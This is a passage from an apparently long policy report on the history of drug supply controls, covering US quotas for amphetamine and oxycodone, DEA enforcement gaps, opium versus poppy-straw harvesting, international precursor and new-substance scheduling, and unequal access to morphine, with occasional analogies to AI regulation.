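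Some diversion inside countries leaves no discrepancy in the official accounts. When a doctor sells prescriptions, the tablets come from a licensed factory, the pharmacy records a genuine prescription, and the accounts balance. Opium that a poppy farmer hides before anyone weighs it never enters the accounts at all. Because officials cannot detect either kind of diversion by looking for missing stock, governments have had to limit the total supply, police the professionals or change how the drug is produced.

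### Amphetamine and methaqualone

In 1969 the American journalist Susanna McBee visited doctors she had never met and came away with hundreds of amphetamine diet pills. Smithsonian Magazine recounts that one gave her a three-minute physical and that others handed over pills before she had spoken. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, had earlier claimed that manufacturers made 8 billion amphetamine tablets a year and that at least half reached the illegal market. King, in *The Drug Hang Up, America's Fifty-Year Folly*, warns that officials could easily inflate such figures. But doctors were almost certainly a major source. Rasmussen (2008), in *America's First Amphetamine Epidemic 1929–1971*, calls the epidemic mainly iatrogenic, meaning caused by medical treatment, and places its peak around 1969.

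The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 gave the US government the power to set annual national production quotas for drugs in the Act's Schedules I and II. These schedules differ from those of the UN treaties. Schedule I contains drugs with no accepted medical use, and Schedule II contains the medicines under the strictest control. Officials moved amphetamine to Schedule II in 1971, restricted production in 1972 and proposed sharper cuts for 1973. In April 1973 they also recalled most diet drugs containing amphetamine and banned interstate shipments of injectable amphetamines, according to Time's *Medicine* (1973).

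Legal supply fell steeply, and misuse seems to have fallen with it. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* reports that methamphetamine, a stronger relative of amphetamine, lost popularity until the late 1980s. The decline cannot be attributed to the quotas alone, because the recall and stricter prescription rules came at almost the same time. Doctors could also resist the restrictions. One Wisconsin physician warned in 1977 that if the government prohibited amphetamines, he would go underground or there would be a large increase in local cases of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder for which the drug remained an accepted treatment.

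*Epidemic of illicit drug use, mechanisms of action/addiction and stroke* explains that when methamphetamine returned, much of it came from amateur laboratories, where it was cheap and easy to make. Rasmussen estimates that by 2008 about as many Americans misused or depended on stimulants as at the peak, and that total consumption of prescribed amphetamines had also returned to its old level. Because the population had grown by about half, the rates per person were still roughly a third lower. The restrictions of the 1970s had reduced the problem for a couple of decades but had not ended it.

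Methaqualone, a sedative best known as Quaalude, is the more successful case. Points' *Quaalude*, an article on a drug history blog, explains that an American company introduced it in 1965 and advertised it as having no record of addiction. By the end of 1973 it was in Schedule II, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which had just taken over the quotas, cut production every year. Thieves still stole it from factories and warehouses, and chains of clinics known as "scrip mills" sold prescriptions for it. In 1981 the last American manufacturer stopped production and the DEA lowered the quota to zero. Congress then moved the drug to Schedule I, on 27 August 1984 according to DEA's *Scheduling Actions* (2024). American diplomats also pressed other countries to close their factories.

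By the mid-1980s methaqualone had mostly disappeared from the United States. Points credits early action, only eight years after the drug went on sale, and a focus on manufacturers and prescribers instead of users. Both probably helped. It also helped that doctors could prescribe other sedatives, so few patients depended on methaqualone. Because those alternatives were available, its disappearance does not prove that Americans misused fewer sedatives overall. Illegal producers in South Africa and India still make counterfeit versions.

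Methaqualone is weak evidence for licensed exceptions, because diversion continued despite lower and lower quotas while the exception lasted, and largely ended only after legal production did. Success was also not typical. Nachlis (2018) describes American attempts to regulate popular psychiatric drugs from the 1940s to the 1980s as halting and largely unsuccessful because medicine was so independent of political control.

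### How the oxycodone quota grew

Oxycodone is an opioid painkiller in Schedule II. Each year, after receiving the FDA's estimate of medical need, the DEA sets a national quota for oxycodone and divides it among the companies that make the drug in bulk. Companies that turn the bulk drug into tablets need a separate procurement quota. In principle, these quotas tightly limit every stage of manufacture.

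The weakness was in how officials measured need. The law requires them to consider each manufacturer's current sales and the national trend in sales. In 1996, for example, the DEA raised its quota for hydrocodone, another opioid, after reviewing one company's 1995 sales and its forecast for the coming year. The DEA said the increase was necessary to meet the country's medical needs.

That same year Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a tablet that released a large dose of oxycodone slowly. Crushing the tablet released the whole dose at once. Purdue promoted the drug aggressively, and OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. In 2007 the company and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug.

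Regulators had noticed the trend early. For 2002 the DEA set the oxycodone quotas below what Purdue wanted, but it told congressional auditors that it struggled to find a level that would supply patients and also limit abuse. In the following years the quota rose again. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), an investigation by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, gives these figures:

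| Year | National oxycodone quota (kg) |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 |
| 2013 | 153,750 |
| 2014 | 149,375 |
| 2015 | 141,375 |
| 2016 | 139,150 |
| 2017 | 101,500 |
| 2018 | 95,692 |

The 2013 quota was almost four and a half times the 2002 quota, a rise of 346 per cent. Reports of a 400 per cent rise probably come from misreading the review's statement that the later quota was "over 400 percent of" the earlier one.

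Over roughly the same period, opioid overdose deaths rose from nearly 3 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 15 in 2017. The quota did not cause all of these deaths, since heroin and illegally made fentanyl caused many of the later ones. But it failed as a limit because a company could persuade doctors to prescribe more, report the extra sales as demand, and receive permission to make more the next year. This could happen without corrupt officials, because they relied on evidence of need that the companies they regulated had helped to create.

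Some of the growth was legitimate, because doctors had undertreated many patients in severe pain. Sales totals could not show how much was legitimate, because every tablet a pharmacy ordered counted as demand, whether it was taken after surgery or sold on the street.

When cities and counties sued drug companies over the opioid epidemic, many of the companies replied that they had produced only what the DEA's quotas allowed, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019). If a regulator based a quota on AI training on how much computing power licensed laboratories said their customers needed, the quota would be open to the same inflation and would give the laboratories the same defence.

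### Records without investigators

The DEA had information that could have revealed the problem. Since the late 1970s, manufacturers and distributors have reported their shipments of the most tightly controlled drugs to a database called ARCOS. A federal court made much of the opioid data public in 2019. According to those records, companies distributed about 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills from 2006 to 2012, or about 35 a year for every person in the country. Over two years, distributors sent almost nine million hydrocodone pills to one pharmacy in Kermit, a West Virginia town of about 400 people.

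DEA investigators often waited a year for complete figures from the database because some companies reported monthly and others quarterly. An official told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he could not prepare leads from 2017 orders until sometime in 2018. The database also omitted several opioids in the less strictly controlled schedules, including tramadol, which medical examiners had found in hundreds of fatal overdoses in Florida.

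Suspicious order reports should have alerted the DEA to possible diversion. Companies must file one when a customer places an unusually large or irregular order. In 2008 the DEA set up a central database for these reports, but by the time of the review it contained reports from only 8 of the roughly 1,400 companies. The other companies were supposed to send their reports to local DEA offices, which did not upload them. When the inspectors asked for the local reports, the DEA could not find them. As a result, no one can tell from the database how many companies broke the law by failing to report and how many sent reports that the DEA did not keep.

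The checks on doctors and pharmacies were even weaker. The DEA inspected new manufacturers and distributors before registering them, but it rarely investigated new doctors, dentists or pharmacists, and only two of its field divisions routinely investigated new pharmacies. The agency relied on applicants to disclose past crimes or disciplinary action, and its policy barred staff from searching the national criminal database to check the backgrounds of registrants' employees.

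A doctor who lost a DEA registration could apply for another the next day. One doctor whose registration the DEA had revoked for serious misconduct moved to another state and got a new one, despite objections from the office that had revoked the first. A DEA lawyer called the decision to grant it "a terrible mistake".

The DEA's strongest measure against a licence holder was an immediate suspension order, which stops a business from handling controlled drugs before a hearing. It issued 59 of these orders in the 2011 financial year and 6 in 2017. One reason for the drop was that two large operations against clinics in Florida, which had produced 63 of the earlier orders, had ended by 2013. Officials also pointed to a case from February 2012, when a judge temporarily blocked the suspension of the distributor Cardinal Health because the DEA had not shown him enough evidence. He allowed the suspension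 after seeing the full case, but he criticised the agency's preparation, and its staff became more cautious.

Disputes inside the DEA explain the decline in immediate suspensions better than the 2016 law that critics have often blamed. Investigators and the agency's lawyers disagreed so often about evidence that a former acting head described their relationship as "toxic", and some field offices became reluctant to bring cases. The law made immediate suspensions harder to justify and may have limited the DEA afterwards, but it cannot explain a decline that had mostly happened by 2014.

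Headquarters also expected investigators to complete a fixed programme of inspections each year. Outside this programme, one office ran a campaign from 2013 to 2016 against pharmacies that were dispensing large numbers of pills, and persuaded 134 registrants to surrender their registrations. The campaign's manager felt that her superiors did not appreciate it and just wanted the scheduled inspections done.

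The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found similar problems when it examined diversion from legal channels in 1972. It found that the states it studied had too few programmes and staff to watch pharmacies and doctors, and it called for closer monitoring of retailers and better information on the extent of diversion. Nearly fifty years later, many of the same gaps remained, even though the country had much larger databases.

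### Quota cuts and their side effects

The DEA made the first large cut in 2017, reducing the oxycodone quota by about a quarter. In 2018 it adopted a rule that lists diversion among the factors it can weigh when setting quotas. The DEA could already consider "any relevant factor" and had made the 2017 cut under that wording, so the rule added less than it seemed to.

Congress went further in October 2018 with the SUPPORT Act, which requires the DEA to estimate how much of five major opioids is diverted and to reduce their quotas accordingly. The DEA therefore no longer counts all sales of these drugs as need, although its estimate of diversion still depends on what investigators can detect. In a later rule under the Act, the DEA also reduced the reserve stock for which a manufacturer could receive quota, from 50 per cent to 40 per cent.

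Opioid prescriptions fell by more than 36 per cent between January 2017 and August 2019, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019). The lower quota may have contributed, but doctors had already begun to prescribe less, so part of the quota cut only reflected falling demand.

Opponents of tight quotas argue that they hurt patients and drive dependent users to more dangerous suppliers. There is good evidence that patients can suffer, although quotas are seldom the only cause. Many people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had great difficulty getting amphetamine medicines in 2011 and 2012, according to *Government Report Slams DEA*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In July 2012 the DEA proposed raising the amphetamine quota (RAPS, 2012). Because officials set quotas months ahead,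 an unforeseen emergency can also leave them too low. In April 2020 the DEA announced increases for certain Schedule II drugs in response to the coronavirus pandemic (DEA, 2020).

The argument about illegal suppliers is plausible, but the quota cuts do not fit the dates well. Heroin deaths began to rise sharply around 2010, when the oxycodone quota was still growing, and the first large cut came seven years later. Other restrictions fit the dates better. Purdue introduced a harder-to-crush version of OxyContin in 2010, and the raids on Florida clinics soon followed. A presidential commission reported the hypothesis that the new tablets, together with scarcer and more expensive prescription opioids, had pushed some users towards heroin and illegal synthetic drugs.

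The Inspector General's review must be wrong that the opioid death rate rose by 71 per cent a year from 2013 to 2017. Four years of such growth would have multiplied the rate more than eightfold, so a 2017 rate of 15 deaths per 100,000 would imply a 2013 rate below that of 2000. The percentage matches the growth in deaths from synthetic opioids, chiefly fentanyl. By the time the DEA cut the oxycodone quota substantially, illegal fentanyl was already driving the increase in deaths, and a limit on licensed factories could not reduce its supply.

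The harm from restricting supply therefore depends largely on when it happens. Officials ended the legal supply of methaqualone before many patients relied on it. They let the oxycodone market grow for more than a decade before cutting supply, so the cut affected people who were already dependent and knew where to find a substitute. An earlier limit would probably have prevented more addiction and pushed fewer people towards heroin.

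### Opium gum and poppy straw

Farmers present a different problem because they can divert a drug before it is recorded. India and Turkey both grow opium poppies under government licence, but they harvest them differently.

In India, most licensed farmers cut shallow slits in the unripe poppy pods. A milky sap seeps out and dries into a brown gum called opium, which the farmers scrape off by hand over several days. Opium keeps for a long time, is easy to hide and can be smoked or sold without further processing. Officials never see how much each field produced, so they cannot tell whether a farmer has delivered the whole crop. Illegal buyers usually pay much more than the official price.

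The Indian government has tried to solve this by setting a minimum yield per hectare. A farmer who delivers less can lose the licence. This discourages large thefts, but a farmer with a good harvest can deliver slightly more than the minimum and sell the rest illegally. If officials raise the minimum to prevent this, they also punish honest farmers whose crops were damaged by hail or disease.

Turkey once had the same problem. American officials blamed its farmers for most of the heroin that reached the United States in the late 1960s, though others disputed the share. Under American pressure, Turkey banned poppy growing in the early 1970s. When it allowed cultivation again in 1974, it switched to poppy straw, and farmers had to leave the pods uncut, let them dry on the plant and deliver them whole.

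The change made theft much harder for two reasons. First, straw is bulky. A thief would need well over 100 kilograms of dried pods, and the means to process them, to get the morphine in about nine kilograms of opium. Second, a farmer who secretly collects gum has to cut the pods, which leaves visible scars. An inspector can find these scars in the field or when the farmer delivers the crop, without knowing how much the field should have yielded.

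International monitors have reported little or no diversion from Turkey's legal crop since the change. Estimates of diversion in India have ranged from under 10 per cent to about 30 per cent of the harvest. None is based on a direct count, because nobody knows the true size of the crop. India delivered roughly 283 tons of opium in 2023. If farmers had held back 10 per cent of the true harvest, they would have kept about 31 tons, and at 30 per cent, about 121 tons. These figures apply older estimates to a recent crop, so they illustrate the uncertainty rather than measure current losses.

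The harvesting method is probably the main reason for the difference between the two countries, but it may not be the only one. Opium use has a long history in parts of India, so a farmer there may find a buyer close to home, whereas Turkish farmers sold mostly to exporters. Still, Turkey's own record before and after 1974 supports this explanation. The country kept a legal poppy industry throughout the later period by making the product that farmers handle much less useful to a thief. An AI regulator could similarly let researchers query a model inside a supervised facility without giving them its weights.

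The American heroin trade continued after Turkey's success. Heroin made from illegal Mexican poppies replaced much of the lost supply within a few years.

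## What happened when suppliers turned to precursors and unlisted substances?

Makers of synthetic drugs can work without poppies or a licensed factory, but they need chemicals, many of which companies trade for ordinary industrial purposes. Governments agreed to control these precursors in Article 12 of the third drug treaty, the United Nations' *Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances* (1988). Traffickers have since changed their ingredients repeatedly, and some have changed the drug itself so that it no longer matches anything on the lists of controlled drugs.

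### Notice before export

The treaty's two tables of precursors listed 51 chemicals at the end of 2024, up from 33 in January 2023. Every party must monitor international trade in all of these chemicals, and companies must report suspicious orders. A government must also be able to seize a listed chemical if there is "sufficient evidence" that someone intends to make illegal drugs with it.

Exporting governments have one extra duty for Table I chemicals, which is to notify the importing government before a shipment leaves, if that government has asked for such notices. According to the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), notice is voluntary for Table II chemicals, though most exporting countries give it. By November 2024, 122 governments had asked for notices, according to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025). Many of the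 governments that had not asked were in Africa and Oceania. UN News (2026) reports that governments monitored more than 34,000 planned shipments through INCB's online system in 2025.

A notice of a precursor shipment is weaker than the import certificate a morphine exporter needs before shipping. Under Article 12, the shipment can go ahead unless the buyer's government objects, so an official who never opens the notice in effect lets it through. Some countries require a permit for each shipment under their own laws. Others give companies a general authorisation, and a few do not yet control every listed chemical.

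Adding a chemical to the tables takes the same two-thirds CND vote and 180-day wait as scheduling a drug under the 1971 treaty. The INCB does the scientific assessment, as WHO does for drugs, and must consider how widely industry uses the chemical and how easily traffickers could replace it. UNODC describes provisional controls only for the two older treaties, so traffickers can keep buying a precursor while the procedure runs.

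### Why not control precursors like drugs?

Most of the trade in common precursors is legitimate. GBL, for example, is a precursor of the sedative GHB, but it also has many industrial uses and companies trade it in large amounts. Although GBL is not in either table, China told the INCB that it had stopped 39 shipments of it in 2022, totalling almost 510,000 litres. No government could confine such a chemical to medicine and science without shutting down ordinary businesses.

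Officials have to judge what a buyer of precursors intends. Heroin is illegal unless its holder has a licence, but a drum of solvent becomes suspicious only because of who ordered it, how much they ordered, or where it is going. Legitimate demand is also harder to estimate, because thousands of unrelated factories may use the same solvent, whereas a health ministry can work out roughly how much morphine its hospitals use.

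What the INCB calls designer precursors are close relatives of controlled chemicals and are made purely to get around the controls. They usually have no legitimate use, so banning them costs industry almost nothing. But officials can list one by name only after they have found it, and by then its makers may be working on the next.

### Seven years of fentanyl precursors

In October 2017, NPP and ANPP became the first fentanyl precursors controlled under the treaty. Traffickers could start from other chemicals, and the treaty's controls took effect for three more precursors in November 2022.

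In 2023, American officials seized 2.5 tons of another chemical on its way to Mexico, enough to make at least 1.2 tons of fentanyl. The CND voted in March 2024 to list the chemical and a related one, and the controls took effect on 3 December 2024.

Possible substitutes had already appeared. In 2023 the United States reported seizing 650 kilograms of another unlisted chemical used to make fentanyl, and 6 kilograms of a "masked" precursor, which disguises a controlled chemical and which traffickers can easily convert back. The chemical it disguised was not yet on the international list, so its makers were probably evading national laws or expecting the listing. Six kilograms is too little to show that traffickers had switched, but it shows that at least one supplier had disguised the chemical before the CND listed it.

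National governments add a further delay. Argentina took a year to bring the three chemicals listed in November 2022 under its own law, and China seems to have taken at least as long.

Traffickers turned to substitutes but also kept using the old ingredients. Six years after ANPP came under control, it was still the listed fentanyl precursor that police seized most. They found more than 580 kilograms in 2023, although legal international trade in ANPP amounts to about two grams a year. The INCB suspects that unregistered dealers supply it. If so, production has continued even though the listing almost ended the legal trade.

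The clearest success came after the 2024 listing. In March 2025 governments used the notice system to prevent the diversion of three tons of a fentanyl precursor that had been under control for only three months, according to the UN Information Service. It could have made at least 1.4 tons of fentanyl. The same order a year earlier would not have required notice.

None of this shows how much fentanyl the listings kept off the market. The seizure figures come almost entirely from the United States and Mexico, and in the first ten months of 2024 governments reported only one seizure of a fentanyl precursor through the INCB's incident system. Synthetic drug overdoses have recently fallen by 27 per cent in the United States and 17 per cent in Canada. The INCB thinks it is too early to call this a lasting trend, and many things besides precursor controls could have caused the decline.

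### Ephedrine and cold medicines

Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine can be made into methamphetamine, and pseudoephedrine is also used in cold and flu medicines. The working draft of the United Nations (1988) treaty already named both chemicals but exempted pharmaceutical preparations, which left medicines as an obvious source of supply. The INCB now asks governments to control medicines containing listed precursors in the same way as the precursors themselves.

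These two chemicals are also among the four for which the CND has asked governments to estimate their yearly import needs. These estimates are much less binding than those for narcotic drugs, because exporters treat them only as a guide. By November 2024, 185 governments had supplied at least one estimate, but more than 45 had failed to keep theirs up to date, and some figures were over ten years old. Several countries had declared needs far above what they imported, so a trafficker's order could easily fall within the declared amount.

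Recent seizures suggest that the controls don't stop all diversion. Governments reported seizing more than 15 tons of the two chemicals in 2023, more than in the previous two years combined, and Pakistan alone reported over 5 tons of raw ephedrine. In another case, someone declared 500 kilograms of each chemical through the notice system for export from Europe to Africa, and officials suspect diversion. The INCB then launched an operation with 60 countries and territories to look for more such cases.

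Controls on pharmacies differ from country to country. In 2023 Egypt issued instructions to pharmacies because traffickers kept trying to buy pseudoephedrine from them. New Zealand relaxed its controls in April 2024. It no longer requires a prescription for cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine, but pharmacists must consult with buyers and record their names and addresses. Its border restrictions did not change.

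Seizures also depend on police effort, so they cannot show how much these rules reduced the supply of methamphetamine, or for how long. A proper test would compare the drug's price, purity and harms before and after a rule took effect, ideally also comparing them with those in a similar place that had no such rule. New Zealand's change could allow such a test.

Any lasting effect also depends on whether producers can do without ephedrine, and many evidently can. In 2023 governments seized almost 56 tons of one family of designer precursors, enough to make about 15 tons of amphetamine or methamphetamine. The INCB describes highly efficient, industrial-scale methamphetamine production in North America and South-East Asia, and reports that methods from Mexico have reached South Asia and southern Africa. An ephedrine shortage would hurt these laboratories far less than it would hurt a small producer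 who depends on cold tablets.

### Drugs that are on no list

A chemist can also alter the drug. New psychoactive substances imitate the effects of controlled drugs but are not on the schedules, at least when they first go on sale. UNODC's laboratory chief told the CND in December 2025 that the number of these substances had risen from 254 in 2013 to more than 1,400, according to the informal minutes in CND Blog's *Reconvened 68th Session CND* (2025). Over that period the CND had put 89 of them under control, about 6 per cent.

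The low percentage makes the lists look weaker than they are, because the 89 were the most harmful and persistent, and many of the others probably sold briefly or in small amounts. UNODC also credits the listings with helping to slow the increase, but the INCB emphasises that sellers moved to drugs that had similar effects and were not yet listed. A listing may do both, discouraging some sellers and leading the rest to switch drugs.

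The redirection is clearest among opioids. UNODC has counted 98 relatives of fentanyl and 34 nitazenes, a separate group of synthetic opioids. The CND had listed ten nitazenes by the end of 2025 and added two in March 2026, which leaves 22 outside the schedules.

Listing a new drug can also create a new precursor problem. Dealers once bought many of these drugs ready-made from suppliers in a legal grey area. After the drugs came under control, some dealers started making them from precursors that were still unlisted. In 2023 Germany reported dismantling a laboratory that made synthetic cannabinoids this way, the first such precursor seizure the INCB knew of. European Union controls on nine more chemicals apply from 18 September 2026, with a four-month transition for industry. Eight of the nine are precursors of synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants (EUDA (2026)).

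Some traffickers keep selling fentanyl but add other substances to it. At the CND in March 2026 the American delegate said that medetomidine and xylazine were turning up in the illegal supply and changing the effects of other drugs. CND Blog's *Plenary Wednesday morning session 2* (2026) records the delegate as calling international scheduling inadequate, partly because it is voluntary. That criticism is wrong about the schedules, which bind every party once the CND has voted. It fits the INCB's watch list of unlisted chemicals much better, since governments and companies may ignore it. Officials still need such a list, because most of the chemicals they encounter are not internationally controlled. Governments reported more than 500 incidents to the INCB in the year to November 2024, involving 147 different chemicals, of which only 18 were under international control.

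### One at a time, by family, or by effect

Listing one substance at a time is the most exact method and the slowest. Experts examine the evidence before a chemical is listed, and everyone can then look up whether it is illegal. But UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) records that the three drugs the CND listed in March 2026 had first appeared in 2015, 2021 and 2023. The controls on the oldest, a synthetic cannabinoid, do not take effect until 25 November 2026.

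Individual listings can also burden research. When China listed cannabidiol (CBD), a compound from cannabis, as a precursor, it made preclinical medical research on CBD subject to part of its narcotics regulations.

Listing a whole chemical family covers substances in it that nobody has made yet. China does this for fentanyl-related drugs and synthetic cannabinoids, and Indonesia has urged the CND to consider it for altered opioids. Canada has extended its control of one fentanyl precursor to all of that chemical's derivatives and analogues, which appears to cover the masked precursor that the United States seized in 2023.

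The CND moved cautiously in the same direction in 2024, when it listed 16 designer precursors in two related series. It still named each chemical individually, so any related chemical it left out remains legal under the treaty, whereas China's law covers all of both series.

A law that bans a family of substances has to define which compounds belong to it, and deciding what counts as a derivative takes a chemist. The INCB has listed the specific substances that its own extended definitions cover, to help officials and companies apply them. That suggests customs officers need names even when the rule is general. A broad definition will also cover untested compounds, some of which might be harmless or medically useful, and a researcher would need a licence to find out. This matters less for designer precursors, which have no known use, than for compounds related to a painkiller. A ban on every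 relative of fentanyl would also miss all 34 nitazenes, because they belong to a different family.

A ban based on a drug's effects would cover the nitazenes immediately, because it would prohibit anything that acts like an opioid, whatever its structure. The treaties already use effects to decide which substances to schedule, but the schedules then list those substances by name. Under a ban based on effects, a prosecutor would have to prove after the sale that the drug acts like an opioid, and a seller would have no list to check.

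Proof of a substance's effects may be hardest to obtain when it matters most. Japan's delegate told the CND in December 2025 that two substances then under review had no definitive toxicological record, although the way they worked suggested they were stronger than fentanyl. A court could wait for better evidence, which would lose much of the gain in speed, or convict on a prediction. A general ban on mood-altering substances would also need exemptions for coffee and alcohol, and for pharmacologists, who cannot know what a new compound does before testing it. The British draft bill defines superintelligence by what a system could do, so AI developers there would face a similar uncertainty.

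Combining the methods would reduce some of these drawbacks. Governments could restrict designer precursors by chemical family, since a mistake there seldom harms anyone, and require evidence about each chemical or drug with known uses before restricting it.

Officials can also control the equipment used to make drugs. Article 13 of the 1988 treaty requires governments to prevent the diversion of equipment to drug makers, but does not specify how. In the year to November 2024, governments reported 130 equipment incidents to the INCB, of which 115 involved machines for pressing tablets. A press works whatever the tablet contains, so a trafficker cannot escape this control by changing the ingredients. But presses also have legal uses, so officials still have to work out which buyers are lying about how they will use them.

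## What did the controls cost patients and researchers?

Drug control left many patients without morphine and made the most tightly controlled drugs slow and expensive to study. The treaties, which critics often blame for both problems, were partly responsible, but stricter national laws, poverty and medical habits caused much of the harm.

### Who gets morphine

In 2021 the median high-income country used 125.9 standard daily doses of morphine per million people each day, according to WHO's *Left behind in pain* (2023). The median was 24.9 in upper-middle-income countries, 6.7 in lower-middle-income countries and 2.0 in low-income countries. Use also varied widely among countries of similar income and did not match the estimated number of days people spent in pain or struggling to breathe.

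The 2017 report of the Lancet Commission on Palliative Care and Pain Relief is the usual baseline. *Opioid use in Latin America* cites its estimate that 25.5 million people, or 45 per cent of everyone who died in 2015, had suffered in ways that only medical care could relieve. More than 80 per cent of them lived in low- and middle-income countries.

The gap in medical opioid supply between rich and poor countries has narrowed in recent years but remains large. UNODC's *Opioids for Medical Use* reports that supply per person rose by 263 per cent in low- and middle-income countries between 2015 and 2024 and fell by 15 per cent in high-income countries. In 2024, poorer countries still had less than 6 per cent of the rich countries' supply per person. The same figures imply that they had only about 1.4 per cent in 2015.

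The figures for morphine alone show no sign of this progress. In 2020, low- and middle-income countries accounted for 17 per cent of the morphine used for pain worldwide, according to the UN Information Service. More recent INCB figures, reported by IDPC, put their share at 14 per cent (4,750 of 33,547 kilograms), though the two counts may not cover exactly the same uses. UNODC's total also includes weaker medicines, and about a third of it consists of preparations often used in cough syrup, so more opioids in a country do not necessarily mean more pain relief for people dying of cancer.

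The INCB estimates that at least 43,000 kilograms of morphine a year would bring every low-consuming region up to a minimally adequate level, and factories already make several times that much. Buying enough morphine to fill the gap would cost little, about $145 million a year by the Lancet Commission's estimate, if every country could get the lowest prices that some already pay.

### How much is the treaty's fault?

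Nearly every country has joined the Single Convention, including those whose hospitals have plenty of morphine, so the treaty cannot by itself explain a sixtyfold difference. And supply in poorer countries more than tripled in nine years without any change to the treaty's main rules.

The same rules can still burden a poor country more than a rich one. An importer needs a certificate and an export authorisation whether it orders five kilograms of morphine or five hundred, and a small health ministry may have only one official to handle them. WHO notes that the many authorisations slow supply and that poor coordination between the offices involved can interrupt it. Manufacturers probably have little reason to pursue small orders for a cheap drug that needs so much paperwork.

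India grows almost all the world's legal opium, yet its patients nearly lost access to morphine after Parliament passed a severe narcotics law in 1985. Hospitals needed several licences from different departments, all valid at the same time, and a mistake could expose staff to prosecution under a law with ten-year minimum sentences. By 1997 medical use of morphine had fallen by about 97 per cent, to 18 kilograms for the whole country. The Single Convention requires licences and prescriptions, but not so many separate licences. However, it allows states to adopt stricter rules, and India passed the law partly to meet its treaty commitments.

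Doctors' fears and lack of training also keep use low. In a UN survey from the mid-2000s, governments named worries about addiction and reluctance to prescribe among the main reasons, according to Scoop's *World has enough legal opium to meet demand, says UN narcotics body*. *Left behind in pain* also cites poverty, because a patient who must pay for travel, cancer drugs and surgery may go without morphine even when it is cheap. These problems reinforce one another, and low prescribing keeps the official estimates low.

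Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes. WHO's survey recorded the impressions of officials and others who work in the field, not counts of patients. Half of the respondents from low-income countries thought that at least eight in ten people who needed strong opioids did not get them.

### Kerala and Uganda

The Indian state of Kerala simplified its licensing rules in the late 1990s so that approved palliative care centres could stock oral morphine without getting permits from several offices. Volunteers and community clinics then provided care in people's homes. Kerala came to have most of India's palliative care services, with about 3 per cent of the country's population. In 2014 Parliament made similar changes to the national law.

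Easier access to morphine did not lead to any detected misuse or diversion at a clinic in Calicut. The physician M. R. Rajagopal and two American colleagues reported in the *Lancet* in 2001 that they had found none among the 1,723 outpatients given oral morphine there over two years. If the clinic would have noticed every case, the true rate is unlikely to have been above about 0.2 per cent. But it may have missed some, and Rajagopal had helped to found the service he was assessing. The result is good evidence about a careful programme with close ties to its patients, but weaker evidence about what would happen if every pharmacy in India sold morphine.

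Uganda faced a different obstacle, a shortage of doctors. Since 2004 it has let specially trained nurses and clinical officers prescribe morphine. The government pays for an oral solution mixed locally from imported powder, and published accounts describe very little diversion. The Lancet Commission estimated that Uganda's supply met only about 11 per cent of the need, though that was far more than in most countries as poor. The remaining shortfall suggests that better rules cannot substitute for money and staff.

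### Strong powers against excess, weak ones against shortage

The INCB considers its system of estimates a success because little of the legal supply now reaches traffickers. The UN Information Service, in the same release that makes this claim, reports that many countries still struggle to buy medicines containing morphine. The treaty gives the INCB much more power over the first problem than over the second:

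| | Too much of a drug | Too little of a drug |
|---|---|---|
| Before the year begins | The INCB can query the estimate | The INCB can query the estimate |
| During the year | It can notify exporters, who must stop shipments | The government may send a higher estimate, if it chooses |
| After the year ends | It deducts the excess from the next year's limit | Nothing comparable |
| If the problem persists | It can publicise the failure and recommend a trade stop | It can offer training, appeal to manufacturing countries and recommend aid |

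Under Article 14 bis of the Single Convention, the INCB can only recommend, with the government's agreement, that UN bodies give technical or financial help. It has no fund of its own. Its main effort is an online and classroom programme that teaches officials to estimate their countries' need for controlled drugs. Officials from 154 countries have used it, according to the UN Information Service. Even with an accurate estimate, an official must still persuade a finance ministry to pay for the drugs.

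States had understandable reasons for this imbalance. A shortage of morphine mostly hurts a country's own patients, while a surplus can supply heroin users in neighbouring countries. Governments were also unlikely to let an international board order them to buy medicine. Even so, the imbalance means that a country can understate its need without breaking any limit.

A modest remedy would be to measure unmet need independently. The INCB can already publish its own estimate when it disagrees with a government, and it could base that estimate on the number of people with cancer or serious injuries instead of past sales. A guideline that WHO published in full on 18 September 2025 urges governments to use this kind of data themselves. The method is sensible but unproven, since WHO rates the evidence for that advice as very low certainty.

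A licensing system with enforceable upper limits also needs some requirement to ensure adequate supply. Otherwise, officials will be held responsible when drugs go missing but not when patients can't get them. If an AI treaty set only upper limits, useful research could go undone for years without anyone violating it.

### Getting a Schedule I drug into a laboratory

American researchers face a similar imbalance. The American Schedule I includes heroin, LSD and psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms". A scientist who wants to give one of these drugs to patients needs an ethics committee's approval and the FDA's permission for the trial. The scientist must also register with the DEA and, in many states, get a separate state licence.

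Under the ordinary procedure, the DEA sends the research plan to federal health officials, who judge its merit and the applicant's qualifications. Local agents usually inspect the laboratory. The drug must stay in a securely locked, solidly built cabinet or safe, and the researcher must account for every dose. Work at a second address could require a second registration, even when colleagues at one institution were running the same study, according to BrainFutures' *HALT Fentanyl FAQ* (2026). Doctors who already have a DEA registration can study drugs in the lower schedules without a separate research registration.

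Buying the drug can be harder than getting permission, because few companies make psilocybin to the standard required for human trials. The psychiatrist James Rucker wrote in the *BMJ* in 2015 that one manufacturer had quoted £100,000 for a gram, enough for about fifty doses. A British hospital also needed a licence that cost about £5,000 and took around a year to obtain, and only four hospitals had one. Rucker estimated that these burdens made psychedelic trials five to ten times as expensive as trials of heroin, which British law controls less strictly. He was arguing for looser rules, and his estimate is rough. But a team at Imperial College London also faced delays with its small trial of psilocybin for depression, waiting 32 months between winning its grant and treating the first patient.

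### Cannabis from Mississippi

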